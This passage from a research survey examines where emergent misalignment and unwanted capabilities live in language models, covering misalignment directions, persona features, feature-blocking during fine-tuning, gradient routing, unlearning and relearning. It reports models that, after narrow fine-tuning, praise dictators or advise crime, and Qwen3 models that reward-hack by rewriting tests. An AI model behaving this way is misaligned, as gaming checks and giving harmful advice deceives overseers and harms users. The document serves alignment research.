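Most of these experiments use low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights W frozen and train a small addition to them. The smallest kind makes a rank-one change to a matrix, as ROME does. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, this means training 10,240 numbers instead of about 26 million. Edward Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix can cause emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues induced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with adapters of rank one and rank 32.

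This is good evidence of sufficiency, since changing one small place makes the model misbehave on many subjects. It doesn't show that the place is special, because adapters elsewhere may work equally well, as optimized edits at random heads did for truthfulness. It also doesn't show that the adapter contains the misbehavior, because a rank-one adapter can only add multiples of one fixed vector to its matrix's output. The frozen weights have to turn that into praise for dictators or advice to rob a bank.

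To find what different fine-tunes have in common, Anna Soligo and colleagues computed the difference between each one's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Adding such a direction to the original model made it misaligned. The table shows what happened when Soligo and colleagues removed the direction they computed at layer 24.

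| Where they removed the direction | Effect on misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Every layer of the same model | 17% → 0.25% |
| Layer 24 of the same model | 17% → 4% |
| Two models fine-tuned on other data | reduced by 90% and 78% |
| Only the adapter's own output | 17% → 13% |

The direction passes both tests that the refusal direction passed, and it also works in models other than the one it was extracted from. But all of these models were fine-tuned from the same model, which may be why they share the direction.

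The last row is the most informative about localization. The vector that a rank-one adapter wrote was almost orthogonal to the direction that controls misalignment, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04. Their effects on later layers became more alike, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. Later layers therefore seem to partly convert the adapter's vector into the misalignment direction. One could reasonably locate the misalignment in either the weights that changed or the direction that controls the behavior, which are different places.

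Fine-tunes could also share a direction but write along it with different attention heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines this possibility in three fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's middle-layer activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They trained the autoencoder on text from before any fine-tuning, then searched for features that might explain the change:

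1. They measured each feature on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activation had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o along each of these directions, and kept the ones that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models the opposite way to see whether the misbehavior decreased.

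Ten features remained. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. The change in this feature's activation also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the domains they examined. The activation rose substantially even when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the test questions did not yet reveal any misalignment.

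This evidence does not show that the feature is the only cause. Steering along it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering along a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature, when steered, reproduced the mix of misbehaviors seen in any fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues also selected features by their effect on the same 44 questions, which probably makes the steering results look stronger than they are. Subtracting a fixed vector is also a weaker test of necessity than ablation.

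Fine-tuning also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of them can realign a misaligned model. But suppressing many of the features that are best at realigning it has only a limited effect in causing misalignment in the original model. So a feature that can repair the behavior is not necessarily the one that caused it.

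### Different data, different directions

Soligo and colleagues' direction looks less general when the training data vary more. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, August 2026) rewrote several datasets in another format without changing their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into code that returns the same advice, and insecure code into answers to requests for advice. The code versions produced less misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

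The misalignment directions changed too. The table gives average cosine similarities between directions from models trained on different datasets. "Odd tastes" is a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

| Starting model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
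| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

The direction found after fine-tuning on medical advice is more similar to the direction found after fine-tuning on a taste for bad recorder music than to the one found after fine-tuning on the same medical advice written as code. The high similarities that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore be due in large part to the conversational format of their data.

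Li and colleagues then tried ablation on the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which had been giving misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

Removing the insecure-code misalignment direction may have caused misalignment in the medical model because that model's activations normally lie on the negative side of the direction. If an activation has a component of −3 along it, ablation sets that component to 0, which is the same change as steering by +3. Ablation may instead have disturbed the model in some general way, as random directions did in the aphasia experiments. Li and colleagues didn't include a random direction in their comparison, so it can't distinguish these explanations. It does show that removing a direction taken from one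 misaligned model won't necessarily repair another, even when both began as the same model.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer a different account of why the misbehavior spreads. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging the questions in groups of up to 20 and choosing the best layer for each model probably strengthened this correlation. But they also found that activations from before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

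A behavior can spread between similar prompts even when the training data are harmless. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on contexts where selection by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. Misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%, while answers on most other subjects hardly changed. The training prompts and the gender-equality questions had similar activations in the original models, and fine-tuning shifted them in similar ways. Behavior learned from narrow training can thus spread without a general misalignment direction, though this milder effect may have a different cause from emergent misalignment.

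The misaligned behavior also depends on details of the training data. In July 2026, Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. Turner and colleagues had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, but Rao and colleagues found no consistent relation between such turns and behavior. They present these results as curves without error bars or repeated runs, so the size of the length effect is uncertain.

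Even the security-course control can fail. In Nadaf's experiments with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the security-course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the misalignment rate also changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. A small change in the rate after an ablation is therefore weak evidence unless the comparison uses the same questions and the same judge.

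### Penalizing features during training

If a few features carry the misalignment, preventing fine-tuning from strengthening them should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They selected 20 features at layer 20 by a procedure much like that of Wang and colleagues, choosing ones that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. Then they fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice with an added penalty:

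total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × blocking loss

The blocking loss compares each feature's activation z with its value z₀ in a frozen copy of the original model. For features that normally rise with misalignment, it adds a penalty of max(0, z − z₀)². If z₀ is 2, an activation of 5 adds a penalty of 9, and an activation of 1 adds none. For features that normally fall, the loss penalizes activations below z₀ instead. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to learning the task.

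After one pass through the data without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of a separate set of test questions. The rate was 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher value. Freezing layers 21 to 32 worked better, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any added incoherence. The same 20 features also helped reduce misalignment when models were trained on bad advice in other fields. One setting cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains, while the models remained almost as good at giving the bad advice they were trained to give.

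Several controls support the choice of features. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect on misalignment, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most had only a partial effect. Randomly swapping which features the penalty held down and which it held up also made it less effective. Nobody optimized the random set, so that control is fairly weak. But the comparison with the most-changed features shows that choosing features by steering tests worked better than choosing them by how much they had changed.

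### Why the misalignment returned

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two passes with λ at 3,000, the rate was about 32%. They consider three explanations, more than one of which could be true.

The first possibility is that enough training changed what the autoencoder's features represent, since the autoencoder describes the original model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that it still reconstructed layer 20's activations accurately. This makes a large change less likely, but it doesn't show that each feature still has the same effect on behavior. Steering the new misaligned model with the original 20 features would have tested this more directly, but the researchers reused those features' earlier steering scores instead.

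Another explanation is that later layers learned to work around the block, but misalignment can return without changes to those layers. The penalty at layer 20 can't influence the weights above it, so the later layers train only on the financial task. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment still returned.

They also tested whether changes in the later layers were enough to cause misalignment. At each token the misaligned model generated, they replaced its whole layer-20 activation with the one the original model would have had. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, none were incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. The retrained later layers therefore could not produce the misalignment by themselves. This places the cause at or before layer 20, but replacing a whole layer's activation can't show which directions in that activation matter.

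The remaining explanation is that training found other directions at or before layer 20. To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the new misaligned model and found 20 features that could control misalignment. These features had an average steering score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. The score adds the misalignment the features cause to the misalignment they remove. When the researchers penalized 100 features drawn from both searches, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer training.

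The paper concludes that this explanation fits best. The evidence for the location is good, but the evidence for new directions is weaker. Penalizing more features generally suppressed misalignment more, and in the shorter runs, sets of the same size worked about equally well whichever search had supplied them. A fairer test would compare the combined set with 100 features from the first search alone.

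The penalized features may also have become active again on the broad test questions, a possibility that none of the three explanations covers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu take the near-zero blocking loss throughout the longer training as evidence that the features did not become active again, but they calculate this loss only on the financial answers used for training. Measuring the features on the broad test questions would show whether they became active there.

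### Blocking during training and ablating afterwards

Ablating a part after training tests whether the finished model relies on it, while blocking that part during training tests whether the model can learn the behavior without it. The two tests can produce very different results.

Nadaf tried both with one subspace. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. Nadaf defined the subspace from the differences in activations, before any fine-tuning. The table shows the effect of removing the subspace from the activations.

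| When Nadaf removed the subspace | Effect on misaligned answers | Same removal with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.7% → 27.5% |
| Only after fine-tuning | reduced by 36% | no reduction |

Nadaf concludes that the subspace is necessary for the misalignment to form but accounts for only about a third of it afterwards. Either experiment alone would have been misleading, because the later ablation makes the subspace look like a minor contributor and the removal during training makes it look like the whole mechanism.

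The perfect result during training is much less convincing, though, because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. Its success rate on that task fell from 90.2% to zero, so the intervention may have kept it from learning to give bad advice of any kind. BLOCK-EM is better evidence that training can separate the narrow behavior from the broad one, because its models still learned the narrow task.

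The effect also depends on what the researchers block. When Nadaf prevented weight updates from writing directly into the subspace but left the activations alone, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The updates could presumably still affect the subspace through later layers, as the nearly orthogonal rank-one adapter did. These runs trained fewer weight matrices than the others, so the comparison with removal from the activations isn't exact.

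Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a model away from a misalignment direction throughout training raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 51%. Steering along a random direction lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training overcompensated for the steering against misalignment. When they removed the misalignment direction instead of steering against it, misalignment fell.

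Ablation after fine-tuning could not have revealed the return of misalignment in BLOCK-EM, because by then the weights already produce the behavior in one particular way. The 20 features seem to have been the easiest way for the model to become misaligned, but not the only one. If Ustaomeroglu and Qu had stopped after one pass through the data, the features would have looked almost indispensable. Claims that a behavior can't form without some part, or that a model can't relearn it after researchers delete the part, should therefore state how long they trained the model.

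## Gradient routing: networks trained to keep a capability in one place

In the microprocessor lesion study, researchers could check a localization test against the chip's known design. Ordinary language models have no known design to check against, but gradient routing comes close to providing one. It trains a network so that chosen data can change only a chosen part. Researchers then know which part ought to matter, and can see what ablation and retraining look like when a localization claim is true by design. Such a network is a positive control, so a test that fails on it is probably a bad test. BLOCK-EM tried to keep a behavior out of certain features, whereas gradient routing directs it into a chosen part of the network.

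Gradient routing controls where a network learns, but doesn't fully control where the information ends up. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from them. The digits 0 to 4 could train only one half of these numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the other half. In one version, the half trained on 5 to 9 could be used to rebuild both groups almost equally well (average errors of 0.08 and 0.09), presumably because they share the same strokes and curves. With added penalties on large values and on correlation between the halves, the error on 0 to 4 rose to 0.33, while the error on 5 to 9 was 0.07.

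### Label, route, delete

Cloud and colleagues then applied the method to a language model with 28 million parameters that learned to write children's stories:

1. Label the data. They marked every story that mentions trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the total.
2. Route the updates. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five MLP blocks and trained the model from scratch. Words typical of the marked stories trained the added neurons normally, but not the original neurons in those blocks.
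3. Delete the part. They removed the added neurons and briefly trained the model on 64 unmarked stories to repair general damage.

Routing multiplies the gradient that flows back through a neuron by a mask weight m:

routed gradient = m × ordinary gradient

The neuron learns normally from that word when m = 1 and learns nothing from it when m = 0. For the words most typical of tree stories, Cloud and colleagues set m to −0.75 in the original neurons, which pushed those neurons away from predicting the words. All neurons still contribute to the prediction.

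The original neurons might therefore have learned only to avoid a few words. But after the deletion, the model predicted the routed words better than a model trained without tree stories, and predicted the other words in those stories worse. Avoidance alone would have produced the opposite pattern. When the researchers repeated everything except the routing, deleting the added neurons hardly changed the model.

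The first measurement after a deletion can be misleading. In a larger model, with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so the damage wasn't selective for virology. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web pages and retrained it on two virology examples. After this, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on virology but only 0.03 above it on web pages.

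### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Text | When the model predicts | What the text can train |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | the whole network runs | only the assigned part |
| Labeled as wanted | the assigned part is set to zero | only the rest |
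| Unlabeled | the whole network runs | everything |

The second row teaches the rest of the network to manage without the assigned part, so that deleting it later does less harm.

Shilov and colleagues' method differs from the earlier one mainly in which gradients it sets to zero. In an MLP block with output W₂f(W₁x), Cloud and colleagues masked the gradient at the activations, f(W₁x). This stops the unwanted text from updating W₁ but not W₂, because the gradient for W₂ depends only on the activations and the error at the block's output. The mask also keeps the error signal from reaching earlier layers through the masked neurons, which disturbs the rest of the training. Shilov and colleagues instead compute every gradient normally, then set the gradients of all weights outside the assigned part to zero. They do this in every layer, not just in selected ones.

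Researchers used gradient routing to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, and biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, the part assigned to the target capability was one of 32 attention heads plus 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons, depending on the model.

For Wikipedia, they compared this with two filters, one that removed biology articles and one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A higher number means a worse model.

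| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models do better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained on other articles in place of the removed ones. Masking carried a penalty of about 5% on general knowledge and a considerably larger one on subjects close to biology.

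This model is flawed as a positive control, though, because the masks mostly kept it from learning biology in the first place. Even before the deletion, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15% of the training. A looser version, with 256 assigned neurons per layer and fewer masked weights, had a penalty on biology of 30% before the deletion and 88% after it, which makes it a better example of a network that has a capability and loses it when one part is deleted.

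### Counting the steps to relearn

A low score right after a deletion can mean that the knowledge is gone, that the remaining weights still encode it but the model can't use it, or that the network is too damaged to do anything well. Retraining helps distinguish these cases. A model that still has the knowledge in its weights needs only a little training to regain access to it, while a model that has lost it must learn it from the new examples, which should take about as long as in a model that never saw such text.

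Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other text until each matched an ordinary model's loss on biology. They included a model treated with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a standard method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted text.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
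| Biology filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking, after deletion | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model recovered about seven times as fast as the masked model, so it had evidently kept much of its biology knowledge. The masked model took as long to relearn biology as a model never trained on articles about biology or related subjects took to learn it. This slow recovery is much stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed than the masked model's high loss straight after the deletion.

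A generally weaker model might also relearn slowly, so Shilov and colleagues retrained the filtered models from earlier checkpoints, when they were no better at general knowledge than the masked model. In this comparison, the masked model needed about as many steps as the model with only biology filtered out. Its loss fell faster at first, however, so some biology knowledge probably survived in a form that was easy to recover. The difference doesn't show up in a count of steps, which is a good reason to publish the whole loss curve.

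The original routing method did less well. When the models were retrained on 64 tree stories, the one first trained only on other stories was the most resistant to relearning, as expected. The routed model was still worse at tree stories than an RMU model, but it was also worse at stories in general. After Cloud and colleagues corrected for that, routing was no more resistant than RMU when all the tree stories had labels. So training can assign a capability to one part of a network without making that part the only place that holds it.

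Other research on unlearning shows why the score alone is not enough. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), special prompts, jailbreaks and low-precision weights all failed to bring back what a 6-billion-parameter model had unlearned, but retraining restored nearly all of it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that models with almost identical scores after unlearning recover by different amounts. According to *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), erasure often leaves the weights close to their old values, and even fine-tuning on unrelated data tends to move them back toward those values. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that unlearned models that retain more accessible knowledge need fewer steps to recover (rank correlation of −0.70).

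The test can also mislead, because a network that relearns slowly has not always lost more. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes simple rules that a fresh network learns within a few steps, but that a fine-tuned network takes longer to relearn because training first has to undo their suppression. Recovery also depends on the retraining text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that examples about different people or things can restore forgotten answers if they share the sentence format of the original questions. Every model in a comparison should therefore be retrained on the same text.

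### Unlabeled text and leakage

Real labels are incomplete, and a filter lets every unlabeled example train the whole model. Routed networks suffer less from this. Shilov and colleagues measured the difference as leakage:

leakage = (unwanted tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabeled unwanted tokens the routed model saw)

In one run, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After the deletion, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leakage of about 0.7%. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when 40% of the Spanish had no label, and it was higher in smaller models. But this measure uses the loss right after the deletion, so it could miss information about Spanish that remains in the weights without lowering the loss. Counting the steps needed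 to relearn Spanish at each proportion of unlabeled data would be a stricter test.

Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation absorption. Once training on labeled examples has built useful features in the assigned part, those features also help predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. Unrouted words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that coordinate.

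The direct evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish produced much larger relative gradients than English in the assigned part of the network. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the rest of the network, which doesn't fit well with such low leakage. Ward, Hu and colleagues did not find a strong separation in exploratory experiments for *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). Routing seems to tolerate missing labels, but the reason is uncertain.

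### Several modules, and a behavior instead of a subject

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removed the model's ability in that subject and left its ability in the others nearly intact. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, in a network where each module is in fact dedicated to its subject. Gradually turning a module back on restored the ability to the level of an ordinary model without affecting performance on general text.

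The model resisted fine-tuning on roughly half a million tokens of a removed subject about as well as a model trained on filtered data, while the same fine-tuning mostly undid ordinary unlearning. When only half the training data had labels, the model with its modules off was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, while a model trained on filtered data was as good as an ordinary model after 85%. Removal also worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one run each.

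Low-rank adapters did about as well when all the data had labels. They localize the capability for a simpler reason, which is that the rest of the model never learns from the unwanted text.

Ward and colleagues applied routing to reward hacking, a behavior in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on by rewriting the test, and used a monitor that recognized only one kind of cheating. Flagged answers trained only a removable adapter, while all others trained both that adapter and a permanent one. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before they deleted the removable adapter, and almost never afterwards. With the same adapters but no routing, it still cheated about 22% of the time.

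In a larger test, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, many of which cheated. When a prompt then told the model to cheat, the routed version cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered records. They present this as evidence that the method reduces cheating effectively, but it is less clear as evidence of localization. If the deletion had only removed what the model learned about cheating, the model should have behaved like the filtered one. Perhaps the permanent adapter learned something that works against cheating, or the model became worse at following such prompts. They also did only one training run for each method.

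### Moving knowledge in an ordinarily trained model

Routed networks show that a capability can be confined to one part of a network, but not that ordinary training confines it. They could still help calibrate the methods that researchers use on ordinary models. For example, researchers could run causal tracing or attribution patching on a routed network and check whether the method finds the assigned part.

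Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to impose this structure after ordinary training. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP block into many smaller networks called experts and use a few for each token. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts whose use was highest on hazardous biology texts relative to general text. Then they trained the new experts on the hazardous texts and the original experts on general text. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%.

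| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then light RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the new experts removed only 16% to 35% of the score above chance. The effect was specific to those experts, because deleting the same number of random experts in Intern-S2 changed almost nothing. But most of the knowledge remained in the other weights, even after training designed to move it out.

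Jin and colleagues emphasize better figures, such as 42.8% for Qwen3.5 after fine-tuning, which they got by putting the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleting them again afterwards. A developer can do that, but someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the experts, so the fourth row of the table is the relevant one for them.

They also report that putting the experts back into the RMU-treated Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and conclude that the experts store the knowledge. Deleting the experts from this model removes the capability and restoring them brings it back, so they pass the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency. But fine-tuning the model without them, on data that excluded the life sciences, raised the score to 63.0%, so much of the knowledge must already have been in the other weights, where only retraining revealed it.
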